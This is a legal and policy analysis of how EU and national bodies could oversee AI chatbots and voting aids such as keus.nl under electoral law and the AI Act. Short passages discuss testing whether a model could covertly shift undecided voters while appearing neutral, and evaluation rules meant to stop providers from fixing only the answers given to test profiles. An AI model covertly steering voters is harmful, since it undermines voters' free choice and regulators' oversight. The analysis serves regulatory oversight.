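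The Kiesraad does not seem to be seeking that power. After the October 2025 election, it addressed its recommendations mainly to the interior minister, who is responsible for the electoral system. The ministry's annex lists 13 of them, on subjects such as counting, postal votes and the ballot paper. One calls for legal quality standards for the apps that polling station staff use, and the minister is working on these. None concerns the apps that help voters choose, even though the data protection authority had published its test before the vote.

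Even without new powers, the Kiesraad could make errors like those of keus.nl less likely. It is developing a digital system for submitting candidates. If it used this system to publish every valid list in one machine-readable file, makers of voting aids would not have to rely on a language model for party names. It could also send the file to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before each election. The companies could ignore it, but an authority or journalist could use it to check their chatbots' answers in minutes.

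Ireland has gone furthest in giving an electoral authority powers over online information. The Electoral Reform Act 2022 created the Electoral Commission, and Part 5 of the Act covers false information about elections and manipulative behaviour online. It provides for the Commission to monitor and investigate these during campaigns, and to order content removed, corrected, labelled or blocked. On paper, the Commission could therefore order a false polling date removed or corrected, while the Kiesraad could only contradict it in public.

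However, sections of an Irish Act often take effect only when a minister commences them. At the local and European elections of June 2024, the Commission could not yet use these orders and relied on a voluntary framework with the online platforms, which also covered deceptive AI content. In a later campaign, it can use only the orders whose sections the minister has commenced by then.

Even with every section in force, the orders would suit public posts better than an assistant's private answers, because the Commission would first have to learn about those answers. It would also be harder to call a recommendation false than a claim about the date of the vote, since which party suits a voter best depends on how much weight the voter gives to each issue.

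The UK Electoral Commission's enforcement powers cover money and campaigners. It registers parties, supervises their finances and can demand documents and impose fines. Since November 2023 it has also enforced much of a rule that digital campaign material must show who is behind it. It does not regulate the truth of campaign claims. False statements of fact about a candidate's character or conduct can be a criminal offence, which is a matter for the police and courts. If ChatGPT recommended a party without any campaigner's involvement, the Commission would have no spending to investigate and no campaigner to fine. It could publish correct information on how to vote and ask OpenAI to use it.

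In France, a law of December 2018 allows a prosecutor, candidate, party or anyone else with an interest to ask a judge to stop the spread of false claims that could distort a national or European election. They can do so during about the three months before the vote, and the judge must decide within 48 hours. The law's procedure does not cover municipal elections, so it could not have been used against a French equivalent of keus.nl.

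The conditions are strict. Someone must be spreading the claim deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council, which reviewed the law before it took effect, added that both the falsehood and the danger to the vote must be obvious, and it excluded opinions, parody and mere exaggeration. In the first case, in May 2019, two politicians asked a Paris court to order Twitter to remove a message in which the interior minister said demonstrators had attacked a hospital. The court refused because the message, though exaggerated, had some basis in real events, and there was no proof of massive, automated spreading.

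A chatbot's answers are automated, and a popular assistant could repeat the same mistake thousands of times. But a company whose model gets a date wrong is not deliberately spreading a falsehood, and each answer goes to one person. The law also directs its orders at companies that host other people's content or provide internet access, whereas an assistant writes its own answers. A court might interpret some of these terms broadly, but it is unlikely to do so for all of them within 48 hours.

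The differences become clearer with three possible errors by a general-purpose assistant:

| Institution | Wrong polling date | Party that is not standing | One-sided choice among real parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesraad | Can publish the right date and alert municipalities | Can point to the official lists | No power |
| Irish Electoral Commission | Can correct it publicly; could order a correction if the relevant section is in force | Could do the same, if the answer counts as false electoral information | Probably no power, because the choice is an opinion |
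| UK Electoral Commission | Can publish the right date; cannot order a change | Can point to official information | No power, unless a campaigner is involved |
| French courts | Could order a stop within 48 hours, but only for deliberate and massive spreading | The same conditions apply | No power over opinions |

### Whether electoral authorities are suited to the task

Electoral authorities know the facts that chatbots get wrong, such as when polling stations open, which documents voters need and who is standing. In many countries they are the official source for this information. They also know the electoral calendar, so they understand that a wrong registration deadline must be corrected before the real one passes, whereas a platform regulator may treat it as one error among many.

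Their second advantage is trust. Parties that agree on little else accept an electoral authority's decisions on candidate lists and results, and its staff are used to treating parties equally, whatever their size. If the authority announced that an assistant was giving out the wrong polling date, few people would suspect a political motive.

That trust could suffer if the same body judged voting advice. Suppose the Kiesraad ruled in October on whether a chatbot was unfair to the PVV, and three weeks later declared that the PVV had narrowly lost. Supporters who disagreed with the first decision might doubt the second. This risk gives a body that certifies results a better reason to avoid judging rankings than the general appeal to state neutrality does, and it does not apply to dates and candidate lists.

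Electoral authorities also have few people who could test language models. The Kiesraad develops software for calculating results, but checking that a program adds up votes correctly is very different from finding out why a chatbot recommends one party over others. Electoral authorities are also busiest in the weeks when voters ask chatbots for advice. They could hire specialists or pay a university to run the tests, but the specialists would have little to do between elections unless they also worked for another regulator.

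Electoral authorities also have limited reach abroad. Keus lived in the Netherlands, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are American, and a fine from a small national body may be hard to collect. Ireland is unusually well placed because OpenAI, Google and several large platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin. In the EU, national orders must also comply with the Digital Services Act, under which only the Commission supervises how the largest services deal with risks to elections. A Dutch order telling OpenAI how to reduce such risks in ChatGPT could conflict with the Commission's exclusive role.

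Electoral authorities in Europe differ greatly in how independent they are from government. The interior ministry organises elections in France. In Germany it appoints the federal returning officer, who is traditionally the head of the statistics office. The Dutch Kiesraad is independent, but the minister remains responsible for the system and decides which of the Kiesraad's recommendations become law. The UK Electoral Commission reports to parliament, but the Elections Act 2022 allowed ministers to draw up a policy statement that the commission must take into account, and the commission objected. A power to correct chatbots would be fairly harmless if held by an independent body that deals only with dates and candidate lists, but where the government controls the electoral authority, it could help the governing party decide what voters hear about its opponents.

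## The AI Act's high-risk category for systems that influence votes

In March 2026, interior minister Pieter Heerma told parliament that no Dutch authority could act against keus.nl. He pointed to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as a future remedy. He described the relevant category as AI systems that people use to influence voters, but the Act covers only systems *intended* for that use. A site such as keus.nl clearly meets this condition, but it is much less clear whether ChatGPT does.

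### The wording of point 8(b)

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics and migration. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 62*, the purpose is to address undue outside interference with the right to vote and harm to democracy and the rule of law. Such a system must meet strict requirements before companies may offer it.

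The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on how to apply the list and published a draft on 19 May, as Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret point 8(b) broadly. Voting behaviour includes staying at home or casting a blank ballot as well as choosing a party. The election may be European, national, regional or local, so the point can cover a voting aid for Waalwijk or for the whole of the Netherlands. A system can fall under the point even if it influences no one, and whether a party, a campaign group or a newspaper offers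 it.

Point 8(b) exempts tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software that schedules rallies or predicts which donors will give again. The Commission also excludes programs that draft slogans for campaign staff to review, even though voters may later read the slogans. Chatbots that give voting advice answer voters directly, so the exception does not cover them.

A product must also be an AI system, meaning it infers from its input how to produce an output. The Commission says that a questionnaire with fixed scoring does not do this. The Wahl-O-Mat, which uses a fixed points rule, therefore falls outside the Act, although it ranks parties for each user just as an AI voting aid does. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, since anyone can recalculate a Wahl-O-Mat result. If the makers of such a questionnaire added a language model to turn voters' own words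 into answers, the whole product would probably become an AI system, because the Commission assesses connected components together.

### Why intended purpose matters so much

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documentation. An authority therefore starts with what the company has written about its product. If OpenAI described ChatGPT only as a writing aid, a voter who asked it to choose a party would be using it outside its intended purpose, even if thousands of others did the same. The provider of a high-risk system must prepare for foreseeable misuse, but such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.

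Companies can thus influence how the law classifies their products. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of pro-democracy organisations, had warned that, because of this condition, hardly any AI application would fall under point 8(b). In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), EPD welcomes the draft guidelines because they cover more than it had expected.

General-purpose assistants are the hardest to classify because their makers advertise them for almost everything. The European Commission says in the general part of the draft that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A company therefore could not avoid the high-risk category just by never mentioning elections.

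The Commission's reading closes an obvious loophole, but a company could challenge it in court. The Act distinguishes between what a provider intends and what it can foresee, and the Commission partly infers intent from what is foreseeable. The reading would also affect much more than voting advice. Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams, and people use ChatGPT for versions of all of these. An assistant without clear limits would therefore be high-risk for several reasons, and its provider would have to meet the requirements for the whole product.

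The 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), gives such a company another argument. It bans AI systems intended to produce intimate images without consent, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly do so without adequate safeguards. Point 8(b) mentions only intention. OpenAI could argue that lawmakers could also have covered systems without adequate safeguards in the election rule, but chose not to. If lawmakers wanted to cover assistants explicitly, they could use the ban's wording as a model.

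### Three kinds of product

A dedicated AI voting aid is the easiest to classify. The Commission's example is a system that asks people about their political views, compares the answers with party positions and presents the closest match. This describes keus.nl almost exactly. The site would be classified the same way even though it was free and run by one man who called it an experiment.

The Commission does not say outright whether point 8(b) covers a general-purpose assistant that recommends a party whenever someone asks. It says that a general-purpose system stays outside point 8(b) if it has sufficient safeguards, for example if it clearly tells users that it cannot give voting advice. The EPD concludes that an assistant without safeguards can count as a voting aid, which is a sensible reading, especially given the Commission's view of broadly advertised products. The EPD complains that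 this is "somewhat buried in the drafting" and asks for an explicit rule.

An assistant can also stay outside the category by giving only neutral, factual information. The Commission's examples are voting procedures, registration, the legal framework, civic education and objective information about parties, such as links to their websites. The Commission does not say whether a comparison of three parties' housing policies counts as objective information, although a voter can work out a recommendation from a few such comparisons.

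The third product is an assistant whose terms of service forbid its use for voting advice. This ban is not enough to keep the assistant out of the high-risk category if the company's advertising, examples or positioning encourage that use, for instance through a commercial in which a student asks the assistant whom to vote for.

The draft seems to give conflicting answers when a company never advertises voting advice and excludes it in all its documents, but its assistant still names a party in half of all attempts to get such advice. The general part suggests that the assistant is outside the category, because the provider has described its limits consistently. The part on elections requires sufficient safeguards, and refusals that fail half the time are unlikely to be sufficient. This case is realistic, since companies' earlier measures against voting advice often failed.

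The Commission does not say how reliably an assistant must refuse to give voting advice, so an authority would have to decide how many recommendations make an assistant high-risk. The authority would also have to repeat its tests. Providers classify a system before they put it on the market, but if an assistant later refused less often, as Copilot did in 2024, it could become high-risk without anyone outside the company knowing.

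### Information, advice and influence

The Dutch data protection authority believes AI systems that give voting advice should meet the high-risk requirements because of what they do. Skewed advice can distort an election whether or not anyone intended it to, and the company's intent makes little difference to a voter who gets bad advice.

One objection is that informing people is different from influencing them. A campaign uses a chatbot to win votes for its candidate, while the maker of a voting aid wants users to find the party that already fits their views. The authority came close to this position when it denied that StemWijzer gives voting advice, and the maker of an AI voting aid could likewise deny that its results are advice.

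The Commission rejects the objection for AI voting aids, reasoning that a personalised recommendation can steer people towards a party and change how close they feel to it. That is plausible, since a list headed by one party can encourage people to vote for it even if the maker has no favourite. But the reasoning stretches the word "intended". The maker of a neutral voting aid intends to give advice and accepts that it will influence people, which is not quite the same as intending to influence an election.

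Part of the resistance may come from the label "high-risk", which sounds like an accusation and puts a civic project in the same category as a party's persuasion bot. The Commission stresses that political influence is a legitimate part of elections and that it only wants these systems to be safe and trustworthy. On this view, a high-risk voting aid is like a product that needs a safety check before it goes on sale.

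A stronger objection is that most large providers will probably respond by having their assistants refuse to give voting advice. The maker of a dedicated voting aid has to comply or close, but for OpenAI or Google, refusing costs much less than making a whole assistant meet the high-risk requirements. Point 8(b) would then reduce the number of recommendations without improving them. The Dutch authority would welcome the reduction, but people with little interest in politics, who may benefit most from advice, could lose out.

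### The exemption in Article 6(3) and its limit

A system that falls under point 8(b) can still escape the high-risk rules through Article 6(3). It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result.
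- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching documents.

The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies, although the Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly. The Commission's only election example is a program that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written.

The European Commission does not accept that a voting aid only prepares the voter's decision if it produces a specific recommendation, because it then plays a decisive role in the choice. Ranking or scoring is not a narrow procedural task either. A tool that finds the passage on rent control in each manifesto, without recommending a party to the user, has a better claim to fall outside the high-risk category.

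The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a system that does this is always high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences or interests. A voting aid evaluates political preferences almost by definition, so it very probably profiles its users if it links their answers to a name, an account or another identifier.

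A voting aid could avoid profiling if nobody can trace the answers to a person. To be exempt, it would still have to meet one of the four conditions, and a tool that recommends parties is unlikely to do so. The profiling rule therefore matters most for borderline products, such as an assistant that searches manifestos but also stores each user's views on immigration.

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. A company that considers its assistant outside point 8(b) has neither duty. For example, OpenAI could decide that ChatGPT is not intended to influence votes, and it would not have to enter that decision in any public register.

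### Who is responsible when someone repurposes a system

Many voting aids run on another company's model. Under Article 25, a business or organisation takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose assistant, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the high-risk rules had applied in March 2026, Mark Keus, not Anthropic, would therefore have been responsible for meeting them for keus.nl, because he turned a general-purpose product into a voting aid and offered it to the public. A municipality that bought an AI voting aid and put only its own logo on it would also become the provider, unless its contract with the maker assigned the duties differently. A voter who asks Claude for advice has none of these duties, because she is using the assistant privately and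 not offering a product to anyone.

It makes sense to hold the person who creates the risk responsible, but that person may know little about the underlying system. Keus could test his site's answers, but he could not inspect Claude's training data or repair the model. Under Article 25, the original provider normally has to cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban in the terms of service could exempt the large company from helping and leave the small one with duties it can hardly fulfil. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

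### What a voting adviser would have to do

The main requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. They apply to recruitment software and border control as well, so none of them mentions parties or manifestos. For a voting adviser, they would mean roughly the following:

| Requirement | Application to voting advice |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify likely harms, such as leaving out a party, reduce them and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use |
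| Data quality (Article 10) | Use relevant data that are as complete and correct as possible, such as official candidate lists and current manifestos, and check them for bias |
| Documentation and instructions (Articles 11 and 13) | Explain how the system works, how the provider tested it and where it is unreliable |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically so that the provider can trace errors |
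| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people who understand the system's limits to intervene or stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, state how accurate the system is and protect it against manipulation |

The data requirement would have prevented the worst errors at keus.nl, because a provider that had to use complete and correct data could not have let a language model guess which parties were standing in Arnhem. The minister was also worried that people could spread disinformation to influence the output of language models. Providers would have to guard against this too, for example by limiting the sources a voting aid may use.

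Accuracy is harder to define. The Act does not set a minimum. A provider could report that its system describes 95% of party positions correctly without revealing how rarely it matches the CDA's supporters to the CDA. A published figure would still be an improvement, because journalists and authorities could check it.

Logs would help an authority find out what a system had told voters before an election. They would also contain people's political opinions, so keeping more of them creates a privacy risk. Even a small site like keus.nl produces too many answers for someone to read each one first, but staff could check samples and switch the tool off for a municipality when they found a mistake. In the Commission's view, a person's involvement does not change a system's classification, so a tool does not escape the high-risk category just because voters make the final decision themselves.

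Providers of voting aids would carry out the required conformity assessment themselves. In a letter to the Dutch parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) notes that biometrics is the only area of Annex III that needs outside assessors. An authority would thus normally see the evidence only if it asked for it after the launch. Harmonised standards, technical specifications that bring a presumption of compliance, would make the provider's assessment easier. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management, and small and medium-sized companies may meet the Act's quality management requirements in a simplified form.

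### Supervision by data protection authorities

The Act normally lets member states choose their market surveillance authorities, but Article 74(8) limits that choice for AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Governments must appoint their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, which come from the EU's data protection rules for the police. The body may not take instructions and must have its own staff and budget. Its members can lose their posts early only for serious reasons.

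The limit fits voting advice well because it keeps oversight away from ministers. An electoral authority could take on oversight if it met all the conditions, but Germany's federal returning officer, whom the interior ministry appoints, would not meet them.

On 20 April 2026 the Dutch government presented a plan with ten market surveillance authorities. In it, the State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate assigns "democratic processes" to the data protection authority, along with education, employment, law enforcement, migration and most other parts of Annex III. In sectors that already have a suitable regulator, such as banking, that regulator also oversees AI. The government saw no such regulator for elections. It wanted to avoid giving several regulators new mandates and making each build its own AI expertise.

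The plan largely follows advice that the data protection authority had written with the RDI, the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure. The heads of the other inspectorates had also approved the advice, which makes it look less like an authority asking for more power. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024) lists regulators with which the market surveillance authorities should cooperate, including the education inspectorate and the ACM. The Kiesraad is not on this list, although it knows better than any of them which parties are standing.

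The authority would separate supervision of the AI Act from GDPR enforcement. One board member would be responsible for the Act, and decisions under it would need that member's consent. This should prevent privacy concerns from dominating every case, which matters because a voting aid can fully protect its users' data and still recommend a party that does not exist.

The authority does not have these powers yet. When the government presented the plan, the bill still had to go through a public consultation, several reviews, the Council of State and both chambers of parliament. The government would submit the bill only once it had found the money. It accepted that the law would probably be late but pointed out that companies must obey the AI Act from the date its duties apply, even without a Dutch law.

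The German government's bill of February 2026, by contrast, would give the task to an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur, which also coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act. One organisation would then be responsible for both laws, but the German data protection authorities had objected, arguing that Article 74(8) was meant to give them the task.

Ireland included its Electoral Commission among the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act. These bodies can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is insufficient, ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test. The Dutch list includes the human rights institute, the data protection authority and several judicial bodies, but again not the Kiesraad. Adding the Kiesraad would give the data protection authority a partner with electoral expertise, and the Kiesraad would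 not have to judge voting advice itself.

National authorities will mainly supervise products like keus.nl that are built on another company's model. Most large assistants run on their provider's own model, and the AI Office is generally responsible for these. The Dutch authority could therefore test ChatGPT again, but it would not normally decide whether ChatGPT is high-risk.

### The postponement to December 2027

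The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under the original date, a Dutch voting aid would have had to meet the requirements without finished standards and under an authority that had no powers.

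However, the delay means that several elections will take place before these rules apply. The Dutch vote for their provincial councils and water boards in March 2027, France is due to elect a president that spring, and Poland is due to elect a parliament in the autumn. Someone could launch a service like keus.nl before any of these votes without having to meet the high-risk requirements on data or accuracy.

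Some parts of the Act already apply. It has prohibited certain manipulative practices since February 2025, but an assistant that leaves out a party by mistake is not using a manipulative technique. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, which users of ChatGPT and keus.nl already knew.

Some voting aids will remain exempt even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only once its design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private voting aid launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if its maker updated only the party positions. Large assistants would probably lose the exemption sooner, because their providers often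 replace the underlying models. But a company could dispute whether a new model counts as a significant design change, and the draft guidelines do not settle the question.

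## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the powers of the AI Office

Whether a product is high-risk under the AI Act depends on what its maker intends it to do. The Act also has rules for the general-purpose AI model a product is built on, and these apply whatever the product is for. They took effect on 2 August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties take effect. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce them, and it must assign that task to its AI Office.

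In ChatGPT, the model is one of OpenAI's GPT series, and the product is the website or app that voters use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own product, so a company cannot avoid the model rules by offering its model only through that product.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

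According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show this to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

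Providers of open-source models do not have to produce the documentation for authorities and other companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

None of these duties requires balanced answers about political parties. OpenAI could fulfil all of them even if ChatGPT hardly ever recommended the CDA. The information that providers must give to companies building on their models could help someone like Mark Keus, who built keus.nl on Claude, if it included a warning that the model gets facts about local elections wrong. The training summary is less useful because it describes sources only in broad terms. A researcher might learn that a model was trained on Dutch news sites, but not how often those sites mentioned each party.

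### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

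This definition is narrower than the one in the Digital Services Act, which has no condition about capabilities. That Act required Microsoft to assess how Bing could harm elections, even if the harm came from simple software.

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on the duties for such models. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, and named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to reserve the duties for the most advanced models.

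A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties apply whether the model is offered on its own or as part of a product, according to recital 114, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

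Recital 110 of the AI Act lists "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes" among the possible systemic risks, along with false content and harmful bias, but the Act's articles do not mention elections. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own, so a company could accept that its model affects elections and still argue that the effect does not meet the definition of systemic risk.

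### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Providers can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Those that do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. The EU digital compliance briefing's *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, so signatories can still face enforcement.

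The safety and security chapter requires companies to identify a model's systemic risks before they release it, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable under criteria they have set themselves. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the process. They must also report the results to the AI Office and keep monitoring the model after release.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these other risks can include harm to democratic processes, and that companies must develop scenarios of how each risk could arise.

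The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot easily detect. For example, a provider might test whether its model could move undecided voters towards one party over ten messages while appearing neutral. The provider would also have to decide how large a shift is acceptable.

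The Code leaves many of these details open. In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories to help companies apply the Code consistently. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, including ones that involve chatbots. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement tests before release. Such information would be particularly useful for voting advice, since few people are likely to phrase their questions as a company's testers do.

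The chapter applies to models, not the products that use them, but companies should consider the software they can foresee being used with a model. A model that treats parties fairly when given their manifestos may do worse when given web search results. OpenAI should therefore test the model with and without search.

### Whether skewed voting advice is a systemic risk

The main difficulty is the condition about high-impact capabilities. A chatbot that is given the CDA's own positions and recommends the PVV is showing a weakness, not an advanced capability, and a smaller model might do even worse. The experts who led the drafting of the Code want the duties to cover only risks specific to the most advanced models, and on that reading the Dutch results of October 2025 would not qualify.

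Recital 110 supports a broader reading. Under the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and reliability and fairness also affect them. An unreliable model can do more damage when millions of people consult it. But the recital cannot remove a condition from the definition, so reach alone is probably not enough.

Skewed advice also fits poorly with the Code's description of harmful manipulation. A strategic distortion requires some aim, and the Dutch data protection authority stressed that the chatbots were not deliberately biased. The description would fit better if a company instructed its assistant to favour a party, or if a campaign used the model to persuade voters in private conversations. Experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues showed that chatbots can persuade voters when told to, so providers should take this capability seriously, even though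 ordinary voting advice rarely uses it fully.

The scale of the effect is uncertain too. The Dutch test covered one country, but Article 55 concerns risks at EU level. The German study by Atkinson and Saproza found a similar skew in Gemini, so the errors may occur wherever people use the same models. Nobody has shown how many voters follow such advice, or that the errors favour the same kind of party throughout the EU.

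On present evidence, skewed voting advice alone is probably not a systemic risk under the AI Act. But a provider that signed the Code can hardly ignore it when looking for risks to democratic processes. The Commission would have a stronger case against a provider that never examined voting advice than against one that tested it, found errors and gave good reasons for accepting them.

### Did the Dutch test reveal early breaches?

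Three days after the Dutch authority published its test, Bertuzzi (2025) argued in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the results appeared to reveal early violations of the rules for general-purpose models. He reported that the findings had reached the Commission and thought they could lead to further scrutiny or lawsuits.

His argument has some merit. The duties already applied to new models, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. All three companies had signed the chapter on safety and security. The results were so skewed that it is reasonable to ask whether the companies had checked for such errors.

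However, the test measured the chatbots' answers, while Article 55 regulates how companies assess and reduce risks. To find a breach, the Commission would need to see what OpenAI had tested before release and how it had judged the results. The Dutch authority had no access to that information.

The deadline for compliance also depends on when a model was released. Providers have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. A Dutch voter could therefore get the same answer from a model that already had to comply or from one that did not yet have to.

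Mistral's position was even less certain, because if the model behind Le Chat did not count as having systemic risk, the company had only the duties in Article 53, none of which concerns political balance. The Dutch findings gave the Commission good reason to ask all the companies for their risk assessments, but did not establish a breach.

### The Commission's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties:

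| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents, such as the tests behind a risk assessment | Must state the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request safeguards, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation must first raise serious and substantiated concern |
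| Fines (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The €15 million limit matters only for companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code when setting a fine.

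The power to evaluate models could help most with voting advice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and to the same tools the provider's staff use. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging of the Commission's tests. The provider then could not see which voter profiles the Commission was using and correct only the answers given to those profiles.

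Speed is also a problem. Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply. The Dutch authority published its results eight days before the vote, so even if the Commission had issued findings immediately, it could not have imposed a fine before the vote. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Democracy is one of these interests, but a few wrong recommendations would hardly justify such an order.

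Withdrawing a model would also affect programmers, translators and everyone else who uses it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a more proportionate option is for the AI Office to talk to the provider and for the Commission to make the provider's promises binding. OpenAI could, for instance, promise to test how its models treat every party in parliament before each national election. This is possible only if the promises address a systemic risk, so it depends on the same uncertain definition.

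As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any use of these powers on an election matter. The Commission also needs enough staff to use them. When the Code appeared, the experts who had led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. The amendment of July 2026 entitles the AI Office to adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

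### Who supervises the product

National market surveillance authorities normally supervise AI systems, even when the Commission supervises the model. Article 75 makes an exception when the same provider develops both. Its original version, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" in those cases.

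The article did not say that these powers were exclusive. In Springlex's copy of the original Act, Recital 161 said that such systems should be supervised at EU level to avoid overlapping competences. The intention was fairly clear, but a national authority could still have argued that it kept its own powers.

The amendment, published in the Official Journal on EUR-Lex, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" and extends its competence to more products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, this applies from 2 August 2026.

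| Situation | Original text of 2024 | Text in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company makes the model and the system | AI Office has supervisory powers | Only the AI Office is competent |
| Two companies in the same group make them | Not mentioned | Only the AI Office is competent |
| The system is a very large platform or search engine, or part of one | Not mentioned | Only the AI Office is competent, whoever made the model |
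| Exceptions | None | Regulated products such as medical devices; critical infrastructure; certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions; the administration of justice |

The exceptions do not apply to systems that are, or belong to, very large platforms or search engines. They cover the administration of justice but not elections, although both fall under point 8 of Annex III. If ChatGPT counted as a high-risk system because it gave voting advice, the AI Office, not the Dutch data protection authority, would enforce the requirements.

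For most large assistants, the amendment mainly rules out parallel national cases. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all build their products on their own models, so the AI Office already had powers over them under the original text. The amendment makes more difference to products such as Copilot in Bing, which combines a Microsoft product with OpenAI's models. National authorities would have supervised it under the original Article 75, but the AI Office now does so because Bing is a very large search engine.

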